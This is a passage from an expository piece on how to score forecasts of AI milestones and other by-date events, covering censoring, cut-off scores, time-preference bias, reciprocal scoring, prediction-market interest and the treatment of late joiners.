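| 2028 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 2029 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 2030 | 4 | 0.91 | 1.45 |

Ruth leads from the first year, because the nine questions on which nothing happened now count against Ben's 28%.

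### A test with known answers

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) tests the cut-off score in a simulation where the correct ranking of the forecasters was known beforehand. Five invented forecasters predicted when each of 10,000 simulated products from an assembly line would fail. Each product's life was the sum of three random periods averaging three months, two months and one month.

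Lucy knows only the overall spread of lifetimes. Muli also knows how long the first stretch lasted. Hannah knows the lengths of the first two stretches and judges the third correctly, so she should come first. Penny and Omar know what Hannah knows but misjudge the third stretch. Penny thinks it averages half a month, so she expects failures too soon, and Omar thinks it averages three months. The table gives their average scores in months.

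| What counts | Hannah | Penny | Muli | Omar | Lucy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, once every date is known | 0.495 | 0.576 | 0.949 | 1.001 | 1.374 |
| Only products that failed by month 4 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 0.841 | 1.127 | 1.749 |
| All products, cut off at month 6 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.627 |
| All products, cut off at month 12 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 1.339 |

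By month 4, about 21% of the products had failed. Scoring only those put Penny ahead of Hannah, 0.237 against 0.315. The products that fail first are mostly short-lived, so a forecaster who expects everything to fail too soon looks accurate. The best strategy under this method is to forecast as if failure by month 4 were certain. The cut-off score put Hannah back ahead, with 0.232 against 0.275 at six months and 0.479 against 0.558 at twelve.

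Omar and Muli change places between the last two rows. Omar has better information but always expects failures too late, and Muli has less information but no bias. Omar does better on deadlines in the first six months or so, and Muli does better after about seven. Both rows are correct, because a cut-off score measures accuracy only up to the cut-off. A leaderboard of date forecasts about AI, checked at the end of 2027, would likewise show who was right about 2026 and 2027, but the same people could be wrong about the 2030s.

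The method also works on real forecasts. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that predict, up to seven days ahead, when the Nepean–Hawkesbury River will first pass its flood thresholds at eight places. In more than 81% of the 665 forecasting rounds, the river stayed below the minor flood threshold for all seven days. Discarding those rounds would have left little data and a strong bias. With all rounds included, one system scored 3.29 hours and the other 3.74, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). Most sets of AI questions have far fewer than 665 rounds.

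The repair works only if every case is cut off in the same way. An older score, the survival-CRPS, penalises forecasts for errors at all dates if the event has happened, but only for errors up to the cut-off if the event is still pending. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by claiming that any pending event will happen immediately after the cut-off. The score's inventors presented it as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it isn't. In Taggart and colleagues' experiment, which used a two-month cut-off, the survival-CRPS ranked Penny above Hannah, with scores of 0.005 and 0.007.

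### What to ask for

The log score also has a cut-off version. If the event has happened by τ, the score is ln f(t), where f(t) is the probability density the forecaster put on the actual date. If it is still pending, the score is ln(1 − F(τ)), the log of the probability the forecaster gave to it taking longer than τ. A rough version uses whole years instead of exact dates. For each of the ten milestones, Ruth gave 10% to 2026, 8% to 2027 and 82% to anything later, and Ben gave 28%, 19% and 53%. At the end of 2027, with one milestone reached in each year and eight pending, Ruth's total is −6.4 and Ben's is −8.0.

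Metaculus scores its date questions this way. Each question has a range of dates, and if the event hasn't happened by the end of the range, forecasts are scored as if the question had asked whether the event would fall outside the range, yes or no. Metaculus reports that the question "When will a SpaceX Super Heavy Booster fly?" resolved as later than 29 March 2022 because no booster had flown by then. The question's writer chose that cut-off when setting the range, but an analyst who has the forecasts could apply the same formula on any date.

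Some AI milestones may never be reached, and the cut-off scores allow for that. A forecaster can let F(s) level off at 70% and leave 30% for "never". If the event did happen, the full CRPS would be infinite, because the remaining 30% would add error every year forever. The cut-off version stays finite because it adds up error only until τ.

Many people forecast a single date instead of a whole distribution, and it matters which kind of date they give. Taggart and colleagues proved that no scoring method can fairly judge a forecast of the average date while some events are pending. Two forecasters can agree about every year up to the cut-off and still give different averages because one expects the slowest cases to take much longer, and the outcomes so far can't distinguish between their forecasts.

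Medians and other percentiles can be scored only if they fall early enough. Forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2045 will get identical scores at every check before 2035, because neither date has arrived. In the assembly-line experiment, Muli and Lucy's 90th-percentile dates were both later than a six-month cut-off in about 97% of cases. Even 10,000 products weren't enough to show that Muli was better, though 500,000 were. For AI timelines, the date by which a forecaster sees a 10% chance will distinguish good forecasters from bad ones much sooner than the median will.

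### Questions that opened at different times

So far every question has opened on the same day, but on a real platform some have been running for five years and others for five weeks. Statisticians face the same difficulty when they use survival analysis, the study of how long things take to happen, in medical trials. Patients join at different times, and many are still alive when the trial ends. Statisticians call these cases censored because they know only that the event (here, death) had not happened by a certain date.

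The general method in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the observation and then apply an ordinary proper score. If the record is checked at the end of 2027, the cut-off is two years for a question that opened in January 2026 and six months for one that opened in July 2027. The opening and check dates fix both cut-offs in advance, so nothing has to be estimated and honest forecasts still score best.

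Medical data are usually messier. If a patient dies in the second year, nobody knows when that patient would otherwise have left the study, so the case has no definite cut-off. Jonkers and colleagues handle this by averaging over the possible ones. For an event at time t, their version of the CRPS is

∫₀^t F(s)² ds + ∫_t^∞ (G(s) / G(t)) × (1 − F(s))² ds

where G(s) is the chance that observation would have lasted beyond s. Errors about dates after the event count less and less, in proportion to the chance that anyone would still have been watching. A forecasting platform would need something like this if it sometimes abandoned questions without warning.

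The guarantee assumes that the cut-off is unrelated to when the event happens. This assumption fails if, for example, a benchmark's owners withdraw it because AI models have nearly solved it, and a platform then annuls its question about the benchmark. Such annulments remove the questions that were closest to Yes, so sceptics look better on the record than they should. The assumption also fails if someone compares forecasters the week after a breakthrough because of the breakthrough, since the event then determines the cut-off.

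Jonkers and colleagues also point out that no score can test a forecast beyond the last cut-off. A study that follows people for two years gives no direct evidence about their risk over five years.

### Filling in the missing answers

Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, worked out how to score a pending question as partly Yes and partly No. Let w be the chance that a pending event will happen before its deadline. If a forecaster gave the question a probability p, the provisional Brier score is w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p². Yanagisawa proved that this kind of score is proper if w is correct, but nobody knows the correct w.

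Analysts often take w from the forecast itself, which lets forecasters influence their own scores. At the end of 2027, the true chance that one of the eight pending milestones will arrive by 2030 is 26%. With w at 26%, Ruth averages 0.24 over the ten questions and Ben averages 0.39. But Ben's forecasts imply that w is 62%. If the analyst uses each forecaster's own figure, Ruth still averages 0.24 and Ben's average drops to 0.22, which puts him ahead.

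Jonkers and colleagues found such reversals when they tested scores of this kind against forecasts they knew to be true, under four patterns of censoring. The log score with weights from each forecast ranked the true forecast second in three of the four patterns. In the fourth pattern, which included forecasts designed to exploit the flaw, two versions of the Brier score ranked the true forecast last of five. Their own scores, whose weights don't depend on the forecast, ranked it first in all four patterns. Yanagisawa had already concluded that only the simple log version, which needs no such weights, is suitable for comparing forecasters.

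People do something similar when they judge old forecasts by today's crowd forecast, such as by saying that someone who gave 20% in 2024 was wrong because the crowd now says 60%. The crowd's 60% takes the place of w, so the verdict is only as accurate as the crowd's forecast. If crowds tend to underestimate AI progress, this method will favour forecasters who made the same mistake.

The standard medical scores can also fail under conditions common in AI questions. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) examines a Brier score and a log score that are common in medical research. Both are proper if everyone in a study experiences the event, but may not be if the study ends first or some people never experience it. The weighted Brier score at a fixed date then favours forecasts in which the event comes too soon, especially at late dates. In simulations, the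 log score behaved as if it were proper and separated good models from bad ones. Zobolas and colleagues advise using at least 50 to 100 cases, which is more than most forecasters have on AI milestones.

### Several deadlines for one event

Most platforms and surveys ask whether an event will happen by a given date, and seldom ask for a full range of dates. Asking about several deadlines for the same event comes close. LEAP's Millennium question uses the deadlines 2027, 2030 and 2040, and the median answers of 10%, 20% and 60% are three points on a date forecast. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all deadlines, so a weighted sum of the Brier scores at those three approximates it. As with a time average, the platform has to set the weights in advance.

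The approximation is rough with only three rungs. Suppose LEAP dates the solution to the end of 2026 and a forecaster gave the median answers. The forecaster's Brier scores at the rungs would be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. If each score applies to all the years since the previous rung, the total is 4.3 years. If the probability instead rises in a straight line between rungs, the total is 6.7 years. Yearly rungs would remove most of that difference, but would require asking people for fourteen probabilities.

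A forecaster's answers on a ladder can also contradict each other. On Metaculus, a ladder can be posted as a group of questions on one page, but the site scores each question separately and lets forecasters answer only some of them. A person can therefore give a milestone a 30% chance by 2030 and 25% by 2035, which can't both be right. A date question avoids this because the forecaster gives a single cumulative curve, which can't go down.

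When a question is asked with several deadlines, each forecast should count only after its own deadline has passed. At the start of 2028, a fair record would include the forecasts for 2027 and leave out those for 2030 and 2040, even if AI had already solved the problem and LEAP had resolved all three as Yes. This excludes forecasts whose answers are known, but counting them early would bring back the bias against sceptics. If AI had not solved the problem by then, the 2027 question would have resolved No and the other two would still be pending, so the sceptics could not have received credit for them.

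## Does it matter when forecasters get their reward?

Counting a forecast only after its deadline has passed gives a fair record, but platforms such as Metaculus award points soon after a question resolves. Points for an election question arrive on the same day whoever wins, while points for a by-date question arrive early if the event happens early, and otherwise at the deadline. Most people would rather have a reward now than the same reward in three years, which economists call time preference. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) showed that this preference is enough to make a proper scoring rule improper for unscheduled events.

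Sempere and Lawsen distinguish platforms that chose the wrong formula from forecasters whose goals differ from what a sound formula rewards. The elapsed-time average is a problem of the first kind. Dividing by the planned length fixes the formula but doesn't address forecasters' impatience.

### Why an early Yes counts for more

In Hoga and Lehmann's example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three series against Bob, and a forecaster gives the probability that she will win the series. She can win it in the second or third game but can lose it only in the third, so the question works like a by-date question with two periods.

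Suppose the forecaster believes Alice has a 50% chance, made up of 20% for winning in the second game and 30% for winning in the third. The platform uses the Brier score and awards points as soon as the series ends. The forecaster values points that arrive after the second game at 1 + r times points that arrive after the third, where r is the discount rate. If the forecaster reports G, the expected penalty, as the forecaster feels it, is

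0.2 × (1 + r) × (1 − G)² + 0.3 × (1 − G)² + 0.5 × G²

With r = 0 this is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is lowest at the honest 50%. With r = 0.5 the first weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the expression becomes 0.6(1 − G)² + 0.5G². That is lowest at G = 0.6/1.1, or about 54.5%. In general, for a belief q and a chance a of early success, the best report is

G = (q + ra) / (1 + ra)

This is higher than q unless the forecaster is perfectly patient, the event can't happen early, or the event is certain. If the question had asked whether Bob would win, the same forecaster would have done best by reporting 45.5%, because that question can resolve early only if Bob loses. Some questions can resolve early either way, such as whether a particular person will be a company's next chief executive. For these, whether the best report is higher or lower than q depends on which early ending the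 forecaster thinks is more likely.

The ten-year event with a 5% chance in each year shows how the incentive grows with time. In the next table, the platform uses the planned-time average and awards points at the end of the year in which the question resolves.

| | Honest forecast | Best report, 5% yearly discount rate | Best report, 20% yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40% | 46% | 65% |
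| Sixth year | 23% | 25% | 31% |
| Tenth year | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a forecaster with a 5% discount rate, reporting 46% instead of 40% in the first year reduces the expected discounted penalty by only 1.5%. At a 20% rate, the reduction is about 22%.

Asking for a date instead of a probability doesn't remove the incentive. Hoga and Lehmann proved that, under the CRPS, a forecaster does best by multiplying the true probability of each date by what a reward on that date is worth today, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The reported chance of the event happening by any given date is then never lower than the honest one.

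Suppose an event is certain to happen within ten years and is equally likely to happen at any moment in that period. If forecasters receive their scores when the event happens and discount later rewards at a rate r, their best report for the chance that it happens by time t is (1 − e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−10r)). With r at 10% a year, they do best to put 15% on the first year and 6% on the last, though the true chance is 10% for each, and to report a 62% chance for the first five years instead of 50%. As r grows without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible moment. Date scores therefore give impatient forecasters an incentive to report honestly only if the platform awards the scores to everyone on a day fixed in advance.

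### Scheduled and unscheduled events on Metaculus

Hoga and Lehmann looked for the bias indirectly, because nobody can observe what a forecaster believes. If impatience inflates forecasts, the same people should overestimate events that can happen early but not events with a fixed date.

After removing 35 questions whose deadlines had not yet passed, they had 2,005 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. They sorted these by hand, using the resolution criteria. Of these, 775 were about events with scheduled dates, such as whether Republicans would control the Senate after the 2022 election. There were 798 that could resolve early only as Yes, such as whether Ukraine would sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. A further 197 could resolve early only as No, and 235 were ambiguous.

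The main comparison uses the sets of 775 and 798 questions. Hoga and Lehmann kept the 202 forecasters who had forecast on at least 40 questions of each type and made at least 80 forecasts for each type, which left 215,581 forecasts. They fitted one calibration line to each person's forecasts of scheduled events and another to that person's forecasts of unscheduled events, then averaged the differences across people. Comparing each person's two lines prevents a false result if, for example, overconfident people prefer unscheduled questions.

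Hoga and Lehmann also adjusted for topic. Elections made up 25% of the forecasts on scheduled events but under 3% of those on unscheduled events, while technology made up 3% of the scheduled forecasts and 10.5% of the unscheduled ones. Using 80 topic labels, they estimated how likely each question was to be unscheduled, and gave extra weight to questions whose topic was unusual for their type, such as a scheduled question about geopolitics. The table shows the forecasts their fitted lines imply for events that happened with a given frequency.

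| How often the events happened | Average forecast, scheduled events | Average forecast, unscheduled events |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible 100.4% comes from fitting a straight line. Even the highest forecasts on unscheduled events came true less than 90% of the time. But the general pattern is clear, and the slopes differ significantly (p < 0.001). Hoga and Lehmann estimate that if people had been as well calibrated on unscheduled events as on scheduled ones, their Brier scores on unscheduled events would have improved by at least 3.5%.

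The gap disappears at about 7%, where the fitted lines for the two types of question meet, and many forecasts about AI breakthroughs are lower than that. Hoga and Lehmann suggest that people overestimate all unlikely events for other reasons, which could hide an effect of impatience. The formula also predicts a very small effect at these low probabilities. Inflation that would turn 33% into 36% would turn 3% into about 3.5%, which is hard to detect even in a large dataset.

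Only 2% of the forecasts on scheduled events and 3% of those on unscheduled ones were about AI, so the study can't show whether people forecasting AI questions behave the same way.

### Impatience, or a mistake about the pace of events?

The comparison shows that people overestimated unscheduled events on Metaculus. Whether they did so because they wanted their points sooner is much less certain.

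Differences in topic don't explain much of the gap, since weighting by topic barely changed it. But the topic labels are broad. "Technology" includes questions with a set date, such as whether Apple would announce a headset at a conference, and questions without one, such as whether a rocket would reach orbit. Some labels also appear on only one type of question, and weighting can't balance those.

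The gap could also arise because people fail to lower their forecasts as time passes without the event, which would inflate forecasts more on unscheduled questions than on scheduled ones. But the study counts each forecast when somebody makes it, so people who forecast once and never return can't cause the gap. Hoga and Lehmann also repeated the analysis with only each person's first forecast on a question. For events that happened 70% of the time, the gap was then about 8 percentage points, compared with almost 9 in the main analysis. With only the last forecasts, it was under 6. Time preference would produce this decline, since the reward is closer by then, but so would the ordinary arrival of news.

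The first-forecast check doesn't completely rule out stale forecasts. Many people look at the community prediction before giving their own, and Sempere and Lawsen point out that the community prediction adapts slowly when people copy it for points and then seldom update. Someone who joins a question halfway through may copy a number that others should already have lowered.

Optimism about change is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. People may sincerely expect wars, resignations and inventions to come sooner than they do. Hoga and Lehmann's main argument against this uses the 197 questions that could resolve early only as No. Most were about sport, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, since a team can go out in the first round but can win only in the final. Time preference predicts that forecasts on these questions will be too low. On average they were, though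 less clearly than forecasts on the other questions were too high. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would raise forecasts on one kind of question and lower them on the other.

But an error caused by a mistaken belief would also change direction when the question is reversed. Suppose a prime minister has a 50% chance of leaving office this year and a forecaster sincerely thinks it is 60%. The forecaster will say 60% when asked whether the prime minister will leave, which is too high, and 40% when asked whether the prime minister will stay, which is too low. The reversed questions therefore rule out a general habit of giving high numbers, and the sports questions show that optimism about technology can't be the full explanation, but neither set rules out a general tendency to expect things to be settled too soon.

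The size of the gap is another reason to doubt that time preference fully explains it. At a frequency of 70%, the average forecast was 70.4% on scheduled events and 79.1% on unscheduled ones. To produce that gap, points for an early Yes would have to be worth about 1.6 times as much as points for a No. The average forecast in the study looked 227 days ahead. Even if every Yes had arrived immediately and every No 227 days later, the discount rate would have to be about 110% a year. The smaller gap at a frequency of 30% would require a rate of about 28%. Hoga and Lehmann believe that people distort their forecasts less than their impatience would justify, because most like to be honest and many don't know how the scoring works. If so, the true discount rates would have to be even higher. People may be that impatient about points on a website, but other causes probably contribute.

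Public attention could have the same effect as impatience. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how people tend to examine forecasts only after something dramatic has happened, which rewards forecasters who exaggerated its risk and overlooks those who correctly predicted calm. Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that their problem has the same mathematical structure, since in both cases a Yes counts for more than a No.

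AI models presumably don't look forward to points, but their forecasts can also be inflated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On average, their forecasts were 7 to 14 percentage points too high, which suggests that inflation can arise without any wait for a reward. But the models were much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, they may have learned to inflate forecasts from human writing, and the study didn't separate scheduled from unscheduled events.

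Hoga and Lehmann call for an experiment, which could settle whether impatience inflates forecasts. A platform could ask two randomly chosen groups the same by-date questions, award one group its points at resolution and the other at the deadline, and compare their opening forecasts. If both groups gave the same inflated numbers, impatience wouldn't be the cause.

### Two errors that hide each other

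When forecasts are inflated, events happen less often than predicted, but surprisingly-early bias makes them seem to happen more often. These effects can offset each other, so a record can look well calibrated because it contains both.

Suppose that Ruth, whose honest forecast was 40% on every question, had been impatient and reported 45% on thirty older questions and ten newer ones that run to the end of 2030. Twelve of the older questions resolved Yes. By the end of 2028, three of the newer ones have also resolved Yes and the other seven are pending. At that point, 15 of her 33 resolved questions are Yes, or about 45%, which matches what she forecast. After the last deadline, the total is 16 of 40, or 40%, so her forecasts were five points too high.

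For the same reason, the inflation would have looked smaller in the Metaculus comparison if Hoga and Lehmann had kept the 35 questions with future deadlines.

The same problem prevented the most direct test of time preference, which is to check whether the inflation grows with the wait. If researchers group questions by how long they took to resolve, the short group will be full of events that came unexpectedly early, and even perfect forecasts will look too low there. Grouping forecasts by the time left until the planned deadline would avoid this, because forecasters know the deadline when they make the forecast.

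As Lehmann stresses, inflation is also much harder to repair, because filtering the data can't recover the honest answers people would have given.

### Four remedies

Hoga and Lehmann consider four ways to deal with time preference and find drawbacks in all of them.

One way to make up for the delay is to make later rewards larger, so that forecasters lose nothing by waiting. This would work exactly if the platform knew each person's discount rate, but it doesn't, and the rates differ. At a discount rate of 20% a year, points that arrive after ten years would have to be about six times as large as points that arrive today. Long Bets, where two people stake money on a long-range prediction and the winnings go to charity, already does a rough version of this. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the site invests the stakes until the bet ends, but half of the growth goes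 to the foundation that runs it. The reward therefore grows, but more slowly than if the winner had saved the money.

The second is to make unscheduled events behave like scheduled ones. A platform can ask whether something will have happened by 1 January 2030 and award no points until then, even if the event happens in 2027. Hoga and Lehmann think this is the best choice in most fields because it is simple. It also fits well with the repair for surprisingly-early bias. The distortion goes away because everyone's reward is equally distant. The main drawback is that a reward fifteen years away hardly motivates anyone to do careful work. Setting several deadlines for the same event reduces this problem, since forecasters receive points for the nearest ones within a year or two. Informal rewards are harder to delay, because colleagues will be impressed by someone who gave a high probability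 to a breakthrough as soon as it happens, even if the platform hasn't awarded any points yet.

The third option is to give no rewards or scores. This would remove the incentives to exaggerate and to think hard, though people who were publicly right would still gain reputation.

The fourth is to correct forecasts afterwards, for example by reading 79% on an unscheduled question as 70%. This requires knowing how much people inflate their forecasts, and Hoga and Lehmann warn that their estimate probably doesn't carry over to other settings. The correction could also make AI forecasts less accurate. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent AI progress, so any inflation from impatience may have brought their numbers closer to the truth.

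### Scoring people against a skilled group

Another way to avoid the wait is to pay people as soon as all the forecasts are in, before anyone knows the answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

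Paying forecasters before a question resolves could be especially valuable for questions about disasters, because they get the money whatever the outcome. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the company will go bankrupt. The employee expects to get paid only if the company survives, so the best report is 0%, whatever the real risk. Similarly, a forecaster who expects no rewards after an AI catastrophe has no reason to give its true probability.

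Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021. They recruited 1,284 people online and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100. They offered a second group the same prizes for getting closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that the winners would be chosen at random. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and lower is better.

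| Group | People | Error of the middle estimate | Error of the whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes drawn at random | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on the middle estimate (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the whole range (p = 0.03). Both did better than random prizes, which is also evidence against abolishing scores.

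The experiment supports a narrower claim than the proposal makes. Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom the organizers were scoring against the real outcomes. The participants could therefore reasonably treat the panel's forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups that only predict each other have no such link to real outcomes. The questions also resolved within four weeks, so the experiment tested whether the incentive works, but not whether it produces good forecasts for 2040.

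Karger and colleagues recognize that groups can agree on a bad answer. In their example, three people share a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three write 0 without research, none of them can gain by changing their answer. The problem disappears if the others know that one person will work hard whatever they do. Lehmann describes a study of a related method in which people played a simple game repeatedly and quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a control group on a flat fee was more truthful. He reviewed over 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them.

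Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster who has read an important article that the other group missed will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams are unlikely to miss much. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody does.

That answer doesn't help when the whole reference group makes the same mistake, as superforecasters did when they underestimated AI progress. Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 60% chance and expects the superforecasters' median to be 20%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, people care about both the truth and the prize, so their best report is a weighted average of their own belief and what they expect others to say. If the prize matters three times as much as the truth, the expert reports 30%, and the scoring would hide the disagreement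 that a reader most needs to know about.

Reciprocal scoring is safer as an addition to ordinary scores than as a replacement for them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue for using it alongside outcome-based scores on questions that nobody can resolve soon, such as long-range scenarios. An organizer could use short-term AI questions to choose the reference group and reciprocal scoring for the distant ones, though any error the group makes about the long term would still affect the scores.

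### Money locked up in a market

In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. Traders pay when they buy, and often can't get the contract's full value until the question resolves. The longer the wait, the more they lose by not investing that money elsewhere.

Gebele and Matthes (2026) give an extreme example in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a contract that paid $1 if he did not sold for about 96 cents, which implies a 4% chance that he would. But a buyer would earn only about 4.2% for locking up money for most of a year, so the price is also consistent with near certainty that he wouldn't. On a five-year question about AI, if traders want 4% a year and the market pays no interest, they won't pay more than 82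 cents for a contract that is sure to pay $1, so the market could show an 18% chance of something they all think is impossible.

The effect depends on the price. When Yes costs 20 cents, No costs 80 cents. An expected profit of 2 cents is a 10% return on Yes but 2.5% on No, so traders who think the price is too low have more reason to act than those who think it is too high. At a price of 80 cents, the reverse is true. Antweiler analysed this opportunity cost in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*. It makes long-dated prices drift towards 50%. Locked-up money therefore inflates the apparent chance of unlikely breakthroughs, as impatience does on a forecasting platform.

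Unscheduled events also distort prices, because a Yes contract may pay out years before the deadline, while a No contract pays only at the end. For the event with a 5% chance in each of ten years, traders who discount by 5% a year would find Yes and No equally attractive when Yes is priced at 46 cents, although they believe the chance is 40%. At that price, a dollar spent on either side is worth about 68 cents to them, so they would rather not trade. The best report on a forecasting platform is also 46%.

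The historical evidence is consistent with the theory. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the now-closed site Intrade. They found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the end of a market, but that when the end was far off, prices were too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

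Gebele and Matthes tried to measure how much of this comes from locked-up money. They found that, among Polymarket contracts priced at 90 cents or more, for every extra 100 days until payment, the contracts won about 1.7 percentage points more often than their prices implied. They then estimated the yearly return that traders seemed to require and adjusted the prices for it. Adjusting for a return of about 3% removed 48% of the pattern, and adjusting for about 7% removed 88%.

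The lower figure is safer because Gebele and Matthes inferred the required return from the prices of nearly certain contracts, and any real doubt in those prices makes the return look too high. They also dropped markets in which a high price later fell sharply, which would by itself make the remaining contracts look underpriced. The adjustment matters most for prices close to 0 or 100 cents. It hardly changed overall accuracy, and even for contracts more than 180 days from payment, the Brier score improved only from 0.107 to 0.106.

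Prediction markets can make later rewards larger by paying interest. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for some long-running markets. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts stayed closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the sites differ in many other ways, including their users and fees.

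Maresca tested interest by simulating markets in which AI models traded. The traders had the same information whether the market lasted four days or two years, and Maresca knew the true probabilities. Lengthening the market biased prices by 0.72 points, far less than Page and Clemen found. Interest removed about 83% of the accuracy lost in the longer market and raised the share of wealth that traders put into it from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the short market. The simulation suggests that interest works mainly by bringing traders in. But AI traders tend to be more rational than people, and real distant events are harder to predict, which may explain part of the larger bias on Intrade.

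How traders are compensated for waiting matters. Maresca notes that Kalshi and Polymarket calculate interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose contract falls from 50 to 25 cents earns half as much interest while waiting to be proved right. Manifold, a play-money site, has tried lending traders part of their stake back. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* objects that the loan is always smaller than the bet, so traders still bear some of the cost of waiting, whereas interest can keep a fair bet fair however long it lasts.

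## How should people who join late or skip questions be compared with the rest?

The examples so far have mostly assumed that everyone forecasts on every question from the day it opens, but few people on a real platform do. Some find a question a week before its deadline, some join the site in its fifth year, and many stick to subjects they know. Their scores therefore cover different days and questions from other people's, and some days and questions are much easier to forecast than others.

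### Why the last week is easy

Suppose a platform asks whether a company will release a certain AI model within the next 18 weeks, and the chance of release is 2% in each week that the model is still unreleased. The correct forecast is about 30% on the first day and, if the model still isn't out, 2% at the start of the last week. Two hypothetical forecasters, Nadia and Tom, understand the question equally well. Nadia joins on the first day and lowers her forecast every week by exactly the right amount, while Tom joins at the start of the last week and forecasts 2%.

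The company doesn't release the model, and the question resolves No. If the platform scores each of them only for the weeks when they had a forecast, Nadia's average Brier score is 0.036 and Tom's is 0.0004, about 90 times lower. The gap has nothing to do with judgement, because both forecast 2% in the last week.

Someone who joins a question late can expect a lower Brier score without being luckier or more skilled. The expected score of an honest forecast is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.02 at 2%. If a question's probability falls from 30% on the first day to 2% in the last week, someone who joins in the last week can expect about a tenth of the error that an equally able person makes on the first day.

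Tom also never forecasts on the questions that would have surprised him. If the platform asks a hundred questions like this one, about 29 will resolve Yes in the first 17 weeks, before he arrives. Only one or two of the remaining 71 will. His record will consist almost entirely of correct forecasts that nothing would happen, which will make his scepticism look like skill.

### What to do about the missing weeks

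The platform can leave out the 17 weeks that Tom missed or give him some score for them. The table shows how the two forecasters score under several rules, assuming that a large crowd said 30% on the first day and never updated its forecast. The peer scores measure each person's lead over that crowd.

| What the platform does with the missing weeks | Nadia | Tom | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
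| Ignores them (Brier score) | 0.036 | 0.0004 | Tom |
| Counts them as 0 (baseline score) | +72 | +5 | Nadia |
| Counts them as 0 (peer score) | +16 | +2 | Nadia |
| Fills in the crowd's forecast (Brier score) | 0.036 | 0.085 | Nadia |
| Multiplies the score by coverage (Brier score) | 0.036 | 0.00002 | Tom |
| Counts them as 0, then divides by coverage (peer score) | +16 | +34 | Tom |

Ignoring the weeks before someone joined a question favours latecomers and encourages everyone to wait. A platform that did this would collect most of its forecasts late, when they are least useful.

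Honest forecasters expect a baseline score above 0 whenever they think the chance is anything other than 50%, so each extra day of forecasting raises their expected score. They can expect +12 at 30% and +86 at 2%. Metaculus uses this rule, and advises anyone who thinks they can do better than 0 to predict as early as possible. The rule favours people who have time to forecast as soon as questions open. Tom scores 67 points less than Nadia because he arrived late, although he is just as good a forecaster. The rule also encourages people to forecast on everything, especially questions with an obvious answer.

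On the peer scale, 0 means doing as well as the other forecasters, so a latecomer loses only the lead they would have had. BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, defended relative scores by arguing that they give forecasters a reason to enter where they can improve on the crowd, and that those who are right early collect points for longer. The rule favours people who beat the crowd and stay. It also rewards anyone who looks for questions where the crowd has stopped paying attention. Nadia leads in the table only because nobody else lowered their forecast. Against a crowd that kept up, both she and Tom would score about 0.

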